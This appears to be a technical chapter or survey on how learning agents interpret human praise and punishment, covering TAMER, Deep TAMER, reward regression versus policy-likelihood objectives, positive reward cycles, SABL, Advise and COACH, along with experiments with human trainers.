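| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned much faster than the others but stopped improving much earlier. Most trainers had given up by the fifth game because they thought the program could not get any better. Knox and Stone suspect that the small, constant step size contributed to this early plateau. They also suggest that the features may be good enough to express an excellent policy but not to reproduce a trainer's feedback. A policy only has to rank the best placement first, whereas regression is meant to predict every feedback value accurately.

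In Mountain Car, the cars trained by 19 people did better on average than a reinforcement learner tuned to learn quickly. A second learner, tuned for performance over 20 attempts, caught up with the human-trained cars after about five attempts.

TAMER's weighted sum needs hand-designed features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network that works from the pixels of an Atari bowling game. Its input is two consecutive screens, which contain 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn about from a few minutes of feedback. So before anyone gave feedback, the researchers trained part of the network to compress the screens into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. The learner also stores all the feedback and keeps training on it, so it can make several updates for every key press.

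The loss for one piece of feedback is a weighted sum of squared errors over the recent steps:

Σ_t w_t (Ĥ(s_t,a_t) − h)²

The weight w_t is again the probability that the feedback was meant for step t, but the formula differs slightly from TAMER's. Suppose two steps have equal credit for a +1, and their predictions are 2 and 0. TAMER makes no correction because the predictions average 1, whereas Deep TAMER moves both towards 1.

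Nine people trained the bowling program for 15 minutes each. After 7 minutes its average score had passed the trainers' own, and by the end it had passed a professional game tester's. Six of the nine finished with a program that bowled better than they did, which would be hard to do by imitating their play. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same pixels, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning methods in the same 15 minutes. However, bowling was the only game in the study, and the trainers' own scores came from just two games each.

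### Least squares is a likelihood too

It is tempting to say that IRL maximises a likelihood while TAMER minimises an error. But least squares is also a maximum-likelihood method. Suppose the feedback equals the reward plus some noise, and the noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²:

fᵢ = R(sᵢ,aᵢ) + εᵢ

The log-probability of one piece of feedback is then

log P(fᵢ | R) = −(fᵢ − R(sᵢ,aᵢ))² / (2σ²) − ½ log(2πσ²)

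The last term doesn't contain R, and σ only rescales the first, so the reward that makes the feedback most probable is the one that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Feedback from two keys is always +1 or −1, so its noise can't be Gaussian, but least squares still gives a sensible answer, the average. For example, an action that gets nine +1s and one −1 has a fitted reward of 0.8.

In direct reward regression, the learner predicts that the signal for an action will equal that action's reward, whereas under the policy-likelihood objective, the prediction depends on the policy that the whole reward function induces.

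Suppose the house is worth 4 to Fido's owner instead of 2. Under regression, the feedback Fido should expect at the gate stays the same, because the reward for setting off along the path is still 0. Under the policy-likelihood objective, the path's lead over the flowerbed route grows from 1 to 1.5. With β = 1, this raises the probability that she takes the path from 73.1% to 81.8%, so her choice at the gate is evidence about the house's value.

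The form of the loss doesn't settle which side of this line a method is on. Policy matching has a squared error, but it compares policies. Conversely, the model of ratings that Baur and colleagues use has no squared error, and no policy either. They assume that a person who rates a whole piece of behaviour perceives its total reward with some random error, and gives a rating of k if the result falls between two cutpoints:

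P(rating = k) = F(ψ_k − R(ξ)) − F(ψ_{k−1} − R(ξ))

R(ξ) is the total reward of the behaviour ξ, the ψs are the cutpoints, and F is the logistic function. If Fido's owner rates walks from 1 to 3 with cutpoints at 0 and 3, a walk with a total reward of 2 has a 12% chance of being rated 1, a 61% chance of being rated 2 and a 27% chance of being rated 3. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 can differ in size from the step from 2 to 3, whereas least squares treats the two steps as equal.

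Baur and colleagues also model a supervisor who stops the learner when it has done badly enough. At each step, there is a gap between the value of the best action and the value of the action taken, and the probability of a stop grows with the sum of these gaps over recent steps. The learner needs to know how best to behave under the reward to calculate them, so stops belong with the policy-based signals. The method combines both kinds of signal by adding their log-likelihoods.

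### One corridor, two objectives

A corridor with two cells and a goal shows why this matters. In cell A, "right" leads to B and "stay" keeps the learner in A. In cell B, "right" reaches the goal and ends the task, while "left" returns to A. The teacher gives +1 every time the learner goes right and −0.5 for any other action.

#### Regression

If each action has its own reward, least squares reproduces this feedback exactly. The table shows what happens when the learner plans with the fitted rewards as an ordinary reward function.

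| Cell | Action | Fitted reward | Value, γ = 0 | Value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 1 | 1 | 2.89 |
| A | Stay | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.11 |
| B | Right (finish) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Left | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.11 |

With γ = 0, the learner goes right twice and reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, it goes right from A, left from B, and repeats this forever. Starting from B, one trip round the loop is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. Each further trip counts 0.81 times as much as the one before, so looping forever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.1, while finishing is worth 1. The teacher punishes every step back, but each one lets the learner earn praise again for going right.

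A loop like this is called a positive reward cycle because it returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. In the corridor, repeating it is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.82. The teacher could give a larger reward at the goal, but it would have to be more than 2.1 with γ = 0.9 and more than 24.6 with γ = 0.99, and no finite reward would be enough with γ = 1. She could also raise the penalty for "left", to more than 0.71 if γ = 0.9. For either fix, she would have to know about the problem and the learner's discount factor.

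The problem comes from adding up numbers that the teacher gave as judgments of single actions, not from an error in the regression. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward as the central theoretical contribution of this line of work.

#### Through the policy

Now suppose that the teacher takes over in cell A ten times and goes right nine times. The learner assumes that only reaching the goal has a reward, r, that the teacher follows a softmax with γ = 0.9, and that she values each action as if she would do the best thing afterwards. From A, going right is worth 0.9r and staying is worth 0.81r, because it delays the goal by one step. The difference is 0.09r, and the softmax gives "right" a probability of 0.9 when

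0.09βr = log 9, so βr ≈ 24.4

The learner can now predict what she would do in B, where it has never observed her. Finishing is worth r and going left is worth 0.81r, a difference of 0.19r. With βr = 24.4, she goes right with probability 99%. This probability is higher than in A because going left from B wastes two steps, while staying in A wastes only one. When the learner plans for itself, it goes straight to the goal for any positive r.

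If the teacher had gone right all ten times, there would be no best estimate, because the probability of those choices keeps rising with βr. It is 0.35 at a βr of 24.4, 0.90 at 50 and 0.999 at 100. The estimate would therefore grow without bound, as MLIRL's weights do with a perfect teacher. The learner would still take the same route, because the best action is the same for every positive r, but its predictions would become overconfident.

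#### How much the goal-only assumption does

The comparison so far is unfair to regression, which was fitted over all possible rewards, while the other learner was restricted to rewards where only the goal matters. Under the same restriction, least squares would set r to 1, the feedback for going right from B, and a planner with γ = 0.9 would reach the goal. However, this reward would fit the rest of the feedback badly.

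The policy-based learner can also go wrong if it is free to choose any reward, because the fitted rewards from the table, with their positive cycle, explain the ten choices exactly as well as the goal-only reward does. Under the fitted rewards, going right in A beats staying by 0.79, so with β = 2.8 the softmax gives "right" a probability of 0.9.

At B, however, the teacher would go right only 4% of the time under the cyclic rewards, against 99% under the goal-only reward. Seeing her go right even once raises the likelihood of the goal-only reward relative to the cyclic ones by a factor of about 22. A policy-based learner can therefore find out that a cyclic reward is wrong if it sees what the teacher does in states where the rewards predict different actions. With regression, more feedback of the same kind only confirms the cyclic reward, because the objective doesn't depend on what a learner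 with that reward would do.

### Patient learners with human trainers

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied real teachers, unlike the invented one in the corridor example. They noticed that earlier systems that learned from human reward used unusually low discount factors, often between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas researchers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. They also found that people favor positive reward. In two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. These trainers included eight whose Tetris programs could not clear even ten lines per game.

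Knox and Stone first trained new learners with different discount factors (γ) on the reward models that the 19 Mountain Car trainers had produced. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The learners collected more predicted human reward than before but failed to climb the hill. However, the trainers had been teaching a learner with γ = 0 and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead.

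In the next experiment, people trained each kind of learner live. A simulated robot had to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Trainers recruited online pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. The learner fitted a reward to this feedback as TAMER does, then used value iteration to plan with that reward. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, divided among five discount factors from 0 to 1.

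Success became rarer as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). In 35 of the 42 cases, the fitted reward contained a positive cycle. Half of the people who gave more punishment than praise still created one. Some trainers adapted. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more negative than positive reward, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. The experiment does not show whether people would give cyclic feedback even when they can see a learner exploiting it, which Ho and colleagues later tested directly.

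#### Removing the exit

One remedy is to make all feedback negative by subtracting a constant. In the corridor, subtracting 1 from every number makes the cycle's total reward negative, so the learner goes straight to the goal. But it would go straight into a pit instead if falling in also ended the task and the pit was closer. Knox and Stone rejected this remedy because it prevents the trainer from indicating which endings are good.

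They changed the task instead, so that the robot returned to the start when it reached the water and kept collecting reward. In the corridor, a learner that always goes right would then earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 with γ = 0.9. Going left from B is worth only −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5. The learner has no reason to avoid the goal, because it no longer loses anything by reaching it.

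With 107 new trainers, this version worked about equally well for every discount factor γ below 1. Knox and Stone then tested whether the successfully trained robots had learned where the water was or just which way to turn. They blocked the usual route near the end. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 robots found another way, compared with 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. When the robots started ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 reached the water every time. Some of these robots may have visited those cells during training, so the second test is less convincing.

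A learner that looks ahead can therefore get more out of the same kind of feedback than TAMER can, if finishing the task isn't penalized. The result depended on a world small enough for the learner to update the value of every cell about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, a learner has to concentrate its updates on states near its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed this limit, the average time to first reach the water rose from 93 steps to 272. They think positive feedback was again the cause. All values started at zero, so places where the robot had already been praised looked better than places it had never been.

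They advised using γ = 0 in practical applications for now and leaving high discount factors in continuing tasks to research.

### Rating whole stretches of behaviour

Newer systems often ask people to rate a stretch of behaviour instead of a single action, and some developers fit reward models for language models to ratings too. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), is a good example of how researchers do this for simulated robots and cars. If a person gives a segment ξ a rating v, the loss is

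(v − Σ_{(s,a) in ξ} R(s,a))²

The rewards of the individual steps have to add up to the rating. Planning with the fitted reward is more reasonable here, since the person is now judging a total and not a single choice. For comparisons between two segments, the loss is instead cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood of the person's choices. This loss assumes that the probability of preferring a segment is the logistic function of its total reward minus the other's. Neither loss involves a policy. Even with demonstrations, the learner only has to give the expert's segment a higher total than a random one.

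The study covered six types of feedback in ten tasks, with 10,000 pieces of each type. The two unusual types are the "description", which is a score for a group of similar situations and actions, and the "descriptive preference", which is a judgment about which of two such groups is better.

| Feedback | Loss | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, 1 to 10 | Squared error | Competitive, but worse with noise or little data |
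| Comparisons | Cross-entropy | Good with little data, sensitive to noise |
| Demonstrations | Cross-entropy | Best in the swimming task |
| Corrections | Cross-entropy | Moderate noise sometimes helped |
| Descriptions | Squared error | Among the best overall, robust to noise, worse with little data |
| Descriptive preferences | Cross-entropy | Among the best overall |

The two most successful types use different losses, so the choice between squared error and cross-entropy doesn't explain the ranking. The success of descriptions is not very surprising, because the simulation gave the learner the average true reward of each group, which is close to what it had to learn.

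More surprisingly, a robot could perform poorly even when the fitted reward it was trained on closely matched the true one. In the task with a four-legged "ant", the fitted reward correlated highly with the true reward, but performance was well below the expert's. With the humanoid robot, the correlation was lower, but performance was nearly as good as the expert's. Evaluating a fitted reward therefore requires training a learner on it, not just measuring how well the regression fits.

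The researchers simulated the ratings in this study instead of collecting them from people. They computed each rating from the true total reward, with later rewards discounted, and added Gaussian noise in some experiments. Least squares is the right method under roughly these conditions, so the results show how it performs when feedback measures reward. The simulation leaves out raters who praise a step because it leads somewhere good later, or who become stricter as the robot improves.

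#### Standards that shift

Real trainers may well become stricter. Knox and Stone suspected in 2008 that a trainer's feedback function changes over time, and chose a learning rule that gives more weight to recent feedback. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined feedback, given on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, from 50 people who had each guided a program through three visual games for five to ten minutes. They found that very similar behaviour often received very different scores, especially in the two games that involved searching. They believe that people first reward a program for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. Careless scoring could produce a similar pattern, so the scatter alone doesn't prove that standards changed.

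Either way, it causes trouble for regression. Suppose a trainer gives good moves 0.8 and bad moves 0.4 at first, then after a few minutes scores every move 0.6 lower. If the program made most of its bad moves early and most of its good moves late, a regression would score the bad moves at about 0.4 and the good ones at about 0.2.

Ji and Chen avoid this by comparing scores only within windows of ten consecutive clips, about five seconds of feedback. Each window yields 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its scores differ by less than 5% of the scale. They fit a reward to these comparisons and use it to continue training after the person has left. The fitted reward did better than regression on the raw scores when the feedback was high quality. Combining the reward models of all the trainers gave good results more consistently, and in the harder games it beat a reward designed by experts.

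Comparing nearby scores removes the effect of gradual changes in the trainer's standards, but it doesn't change what the scores measure. If a trainer gives a high score because a move was right for that moment, fitting a reward to that score still makes it something for the program to accumulate.

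## Praise and punishment as evidence about the right behaviour

A learner can treat praise and punishment as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wants, instead of as rewards to add up. For each behaviour she might want, it calculates how likely her reactions would be, and it favours the behaviour that best explains them. This requires a teacher model, which here gives the probability that she will praise, punish or do nothing after a given action.

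In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) model a teacher who compares each action with a target policy she has in mind and misjudges it with probability ε. If she thinks the action was correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it.

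| Signal | Probability if the action was correct | Probability if it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

The strength of explicit feedback as evidence depends only on ε. With ε = 0.05, praise is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, and punishment is 19 times as likely after an incorrect one. The meaning of silence depends on the teacher's habits.

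### What silence can mean

Suppose Fido has no idea whether he should take the path or cross the flowerbed, so each has a probability of 50%. He crosses the flowerbed and his owner does nothing. If she usually praises good moves and ignores bad ones, with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, the probability of her silence is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 if crossing was correct

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 if crossing was incorrect

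The probability that crossing is right therefore falls from 50% to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.86), or 14%. An explicit punishment would have lowered it to 5%. If the owner had other habits, the same silence could have raised the probability or left it unchanged.

| Owner's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability that crossing is right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises good moves, ignores bad ones | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% |
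| Punishes bad moves, ignores good ones | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Usually reacts to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |

A learner that fits feedback as numbers can ignore silence, as TAMER does, or count it as zero. Either way, it cannot treat silence as approval from one person and criticism from another.

Loftin and colleagues' first algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), takes ε, μ⁺ and μ⁻ as given and picks the policy that makes the teacher's signals most probable. Their second, I-SABL, also infers the teacher's habits by averaging the likelihood of each policy over all possible values of μ⁺ and μ⁻. Once explicit feedback has made it fairly clear what is right in one situation, I-SABL can use how often she stayed silent there after right and wrong moves to interpret her silences elsewhere.

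### Training a dog to chase rats

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with university students and amateur dog trainers, who taught an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 places around the field, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The researchers classified the trainers by whether they gave explicit feedback more than half the time.

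| Strategy | After correct actions | After incorrect actions | Number of trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually react | Usually react | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually react | Usually silent | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually react | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 |

The counts add up to 227, but only 169 people took part in the two studies, so the table probably counts some people once for each dog they trained. The reward-focused strategy was still clearly the most common, and under it silence is mild criticism.

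In the first study, SABL learned the right response to all 12 places in 53% of sessions. A learner that averaged numerical feedback and skipped silences did so in 17% of sessions, and one that counted silences as zeros did so in 19%. In the second study, which included only dog trainers, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. I-SABL took about as long as SABL to get three quarters of the responses right and was faster only after that, as expected, since it needs some settled answers before it can learn the teacher's habits.

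SABL's own success rate differed a lot between the two studies, so I-SABL's 50% can't be fairly compared with the figures from the first. The learners in the first study also differed in more than how they interpreted feedback. If a trainer pressed several keys during one episode, SABL used only the last, which let people correct a mistake, while the numerical learners added them all up.

### Right and wrong labels alongside a game's score

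Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, apply a simpler teacher model to a learner that also receives an ordinary reward, such as a game's score. In their algorithm, Advise, the teacher labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is accurate with probability C. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

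SABL would give the same answer with ε = 1 − C if it ignored silence and started at 50%. With C = 0.8, an action with two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones has a 94% chance of being right. The learner multiplies each action's chance of being right by the probability of that action under the policy it has learned from the score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If Fido has learned from the score to take the path 60% of the time, two "right" labels for the path raise this to 74%.

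When a simulated teacher labelled every action accurately, Advise learned faster in Pac-Man and Frogger than three methods that turned the labels into numerical rewards. When the teacher labelled only half the actions, with 80% accuracy, Advise was still the best in Frogger, but one of the others beat it in Pac-Man.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who labelled moves in recorded games. The human labels were more useful than those of a simulated teacher. On the harder of two boards, Pac-Man averaged 413 points with human labels, 372 with simulated ones and 354 with none. The simulated teacher marked every departure from one winning strategy as wrong, whereas people seem to have accepted several good strategies.

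These people were silent about 30% of the time. For a second round of labelling, the researchers told half of them that silence would count as approval, and the other half that it would count as criticism. The average on the harder Pac-Man board was 371 with labels from the first group and 410 with labels from the second. Perhaps the second rule was closer to what people already do, since most of the rat-chasing trainers were silent after mistakes. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends *Policy Shaping*'s formula to labels from many people at once.

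### From the right action to the right reward

SABL and Advise infer a policy one situation at a time, so what they learn in one situation doesn't help in another. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, 2014) keeps Loftin's teacher model but scores candidate reward functions instead of policies. An action counts as correct under a candidate reward function if it is optimal for that function.

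Write π*_R(s) for the set of optimal actions in state s under the reward R. If the learner's action is in this set, the probability of the teacher's feedback comes from the "correct" column of the first table, and otherwise from the "incorrect" column. As a general objective over rewards, the method is

R̂ = argmax over R of [ log P(R) + Σᵢ log P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*_R) ]

Here P(R) is the probability of R before any feedback. If all candidates start out equally probable, this term makes no difference, and the objective reduces to the policy-likelihood objective with praise, punishment and silence as the signals.

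Suppose Fido can also lie down on the porch, and his owner wants him in the house, on the porch or in the flowerbed. All three are equally probable at first, and she ignores mistakes. He sets off along the path, and she gives him a biscuit. Then he goes from the porch into the house, and she either praises him again or does nothing.

| What she wants | At first | After praise for taking the path | Then praise for going in | Or silence after going in |
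|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fido in the house | 33% | 49% | 95% | 13% |
| Fido on the porch | 33% | 49% | 5% | 82% |
| Fido in the flowerbed | 33% | 3% | 0.3% | 4% |

The first biscuit nearly rules out the flowerbed as the place Fido's trainer wants him to go, because if it were, she would have considered taking the path a mistake. She might still want him in the house or on the porch, since the path leads to both. Either way, he shouldn't turn back when he reaches the porch, so Fido can infer this from the biscuit even though his trainer has never seen him there. A learner that inferred a separate policy for each place would still have to guess what to do at the porch.

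The method also avoids the positive reward cycle in the corridor. Under the rewards that regression fitted there, the optimal action in cell B is "left". If those rewards were what the teacher wanted, she would have punished "right" in B. Each time she praises "right" instead, the cyclic rewards become 19 times less likely relative to a reward for reaching the goal, even though the same praise created the cycle under regression.

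One limitation is that the reward affects the likelihood only through the set of optimal actions. Fido could estimate from the ten walks how much his owner minds about her flowers because a softmax makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones. In this teacher model, she is equally likely to punish either kind, so her feedback can show that the path is better than the flowerbed but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it explains uninterrupted praise as well as the true reward does. Designers must exclude such rewards from the candidates.

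#### When the learner assumes the wrong habits

Loftin and colleagues tested this version with a simulated teacher in a 15 × 15 grid. There were 192 candidate rewards, which combined 48 possible goals with whether the teacher wanted the learner to avoid each of two types of obstacle. When the teacher was reward-focused, a learner given the teacher's feedback habits identified the right candidate after 65 steps on average. I-SABL, which had to infer those habits, needed 69 steps, and a learner that wrongly assumed a balanced teacher needed 153. A learner that assumed a punishment-focused teacher failed in most runs because it treated the lack of feedback after its mistakes as approval.

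With a punishment-focused teacher, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals. As the learner improved, it mostly acted correctly, and it could treat each silence as evidence that its action was right.

#### Learning commands

In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, the agent also received a command in English, such as "take the blue chair to the yellow room". It used the command to estimate how probable each task was before it received any feedback. After the lesson, the agent used what it had inferred about the task to update its estimate of what the words meant. For the last three of the seven training commands, it identified the task without feedback, although the trainer was one of the researchers.

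Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, then recruited 30 online workers who had passed a tutorial. The workers successfully taught 90% of the tasks. The success rate was 78% when the dog took small steps in quick succession, and at least 91% for every other combination of step size and speed.

### Do people use praise as a signal?

All these methods assume that people use praise and punishment to indicate which actions are right. Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog on a 3 × 3 grid. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk up two tiles and then right two tiles into the house, keeping off the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

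They compared two models of the learner. The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as its reward and plans to collect as much as it can. The action-signalling learner uses feedback to update the probability of each possible target policy π*:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × Πᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

Feedback f can take any value from −1 to +1. Its probability density is 1/(1 + exp(−ηf)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + exp(ηf)) if it was not. With η = 2, the value used in the experiments, a biscuit (f = 1) is 7.4 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, and spoken praise (f = 0.5) is 2.7 times as likely. A larger reward is therefore stronger evidence that the action was correct. Silence is equally likely in both cases, so this learner, unlike I-SABL, learns nothing from it.

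A teacher has reason to avoid positive reward cycles if they expect the dog to maximise reward, but not if they are using reward to signal which behaviour is right. Ho and colleagues used this difference to find out which kind of learner people have in mind.

#### Experiment 1: one step at a time

In Experiment 1a, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take a single step each and gave feedback on every step. The researchers also asked them whether a dog would prefer certain combinations of feedback to nothing. For instance, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and two words of praise to nothing. The researchers could then use each teacher's answers to look for cycles that the teacher thought a dog would enjoy. For cycles that stayed on the path, they only required positive feedback on both steps.

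By this test, 36 of the 39 people knowingly produced at least one positive reward cycle. A six-step loop along part of the path and back through the garden earned the dog 1.20 on average, which is more than the value of a biscuit. When the researchers instead treated the numbers as rewards with γ = 0.99, the best plan for 38 of the 39 people contained a loop.

People might use a biscuit as an incentive and the words "good dog" as a signal, which would make a scale that mixed the two hard to interpret. In Experiment 1b, 40 people therefore used a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and another 40 used one with only scolding and praise. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

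#### Experiment 2: a dog that improves

A teacher might reward early steps generously and stop once the dog knows them, which would remove the cycle. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days". The dog followed a script, but everyone believed it was responding to them. It improved, then did the task perfectly for two days, and on the last day walked the six-step loop. People gave smaller rewards as the dog got better, but the loop still earned 0.67 on average. Ho and colleagues had already reported this experiment and Experiment 1a in 2015.

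In Experiment 2b, 41 people gave feedback to a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average total feedback for the loop was now 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55), so this positive cycle had more or less disappeared. Correct steps still earned clearly positive feedback, and other loops may still have had a positive total, but the researchers didn't test them. This is the weakest result for the signalling account, because a patient enough reward-maximiser might eventually have received feedback it could learn from.

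#### Experiment 3: learners that respond

In Experiment 3, the learners actually learned from the feedback. Each of the three versions had 180 participants, divided among four reward-maximising learners and two action-signalling ones. In the first version, the learner was a dog that moved randomly 20% of the time. In the second, the dog made no random moves. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

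People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. But the reward-maximisers tended to walk back and forth on it collecting praise, while the action-signalling learners went on to the house. People didn't reduce the rewards that the reward-maximisers were exploiting. In the first version, they even gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them.

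The reward-maximisers could learn the task. In simulations, a teacher who rewarded only reaching the house by the path and punished mistakes taught all six learners. People could have used this strategy with any of the learners but did not discover it in ten days of training. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car trainers had never seen a patient learner exploit their feedback, so that study left open whether people would adapt if they did. These experiments suggest that most would not, at least not within a short lesson.

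One of the two action-signalling learners treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally probable. The other considered only the 398 policies that were optimal for some assignment of −1, 0 or +1 to the tiles, which amounts to inferring a reward function. In all three versions, people had more success overall with the first learner. Ho and colleagues explain that the second initially expected the path tiles to be rewarding in themselves, and needed more feedback to learn that only the house was. Inferring a reward can help a learner generalise, but an unsuitable set of candidate reward functions can slow its learning.

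### Praise for being in the right place

People's feedback is clearly unsuitable for a reward-maximiser, but this does not prove that they are signalling correct actions. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in Experiment 1a by their patterns of feedback and found two large clusters. In one, 15 people rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as the signalling model predicts. In the other, which neither model had predicted, 16 people rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden.

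Most of these 16 people understood the task, since 11 had mentioned the house when asked to describe the goal. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go to the house. Or they may have assumed that the dog could already tell the path from the garden and only needed to learn which was allowed.

Such teachers are a problem for any method that takes praise to mean "that was the correct action". Suppose Fido steps back along the path and his owner praises him with a biscuit. With the numbers used above, praise is 19 times as likely if turning back was correct as if it was a mistake. But if half of all owners praise any step onto the path as readily as a correct one, the probability of praise after a mistaken step back rises from 0.045 to the average of 0.045 and 0.855, which is 0.45. Praise is then only 1.9 times as likely if turning back was correct. Fido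 can still work out which kind of owner he has. If she praises him for going both ways from the same tile, she is probably praising him for stepping onto the path, not for choosing the correct direction.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a broader version of this point. A person's feedback may be about a particular action, a wrong guess about the goal, a general preference or how much help is welcome, and a learner should distinguish between these. I-SABL's method for handling unknown habits could in principle be extended to treat the subject of the feedback as another unknown.

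### Praise for improvement

The teacher models so far also assume that a person's reaction to an action does not depend on how the learner usually behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by showing people dogs that took the same step but had different histories.

Online workers had to train a dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In the first two runs, each dog either walked straight through the green tiles, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. On the third run, every dog took the safe but slow route. The table shows the workers' reactions to the first step of that run, on a scale from −50 to +50.

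| Dog's first two runs | Mean reaction | Median reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 |
| Safe but slow | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog was improving and criticise it otherwise. A regression that fitted one reward to this step would average positive and negative reactions.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback tracks an action's advantage, which depends on the learner's current policy. Suppose Fido can also reach the porch by going round the shed, which takes one step more than the path. At the gate, this detour is worth 0.5, the path 1 and the flowerbed 0. While Fido always crosses the flowerbed, the detour has an advantage of +0.5, so his owner praises it. Once he always takes the path, the detour's advantage is −0.5, so she criticises it. Advantage also explains why rewards shrink as a learner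 improves, as they did in Ho and colleagues' second experiment, though boredom could also explain this.

The results only partly fit this proposal. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet people gave these dogs clearly negative feedback. The proposal also predicts the harshest feedback for dogs that had got worse, but their feedback did not differ significantly from that of dogs that stayed the same. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but it is less clear that people are estimating the advantage. They may, for example, be comparing the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with the best route.

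#### Learning from advantage

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback to adjust the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and α for a step size, the update after feedback f is

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Praise makes the action more probable, punishment makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing. Suppose Fido takes the path half the time and the flowerbed half the time, each action has its own parameter in a softmax with β = 1, and the learning rate α is 0.1. A biscuit worth 1 raises the path's parameter by 0.05 and lowers the flowerbed's by 0.05, so he then takes the path 52.5% of the time. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the gradient of expected reward, and the policy converges to a local optimum. The teacher would have to know the learner's policy to give exactly this feedback, so in practice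 she estimates the policy by watching the learner.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising method, in a simulated grid. Q-learning did best when feedback was the task's reward, TAMER when it marked correct actions, and COACH when it was the advantage. With advantage feedback, 29% of TAMER's runs never improved. The researchers generated each type of feedback to suit one method, so the test shows how a mismatch affects learning but not which type of feedback people give.

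They also trained a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons, partly because it forgot those lessons. It forgot them because its regression treats small praise as a low score. Suppose that enthusiastic training has raised the predicted feedback for staying put to 5 and for moving forward to 3. A single +1 for staying put then pulls its prediction down towards 1. If the prediction falls below 3, the robot moves forward, even though the trainer praised it for staying put. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The trainer was again one of the researchers and knew how to make use of this.

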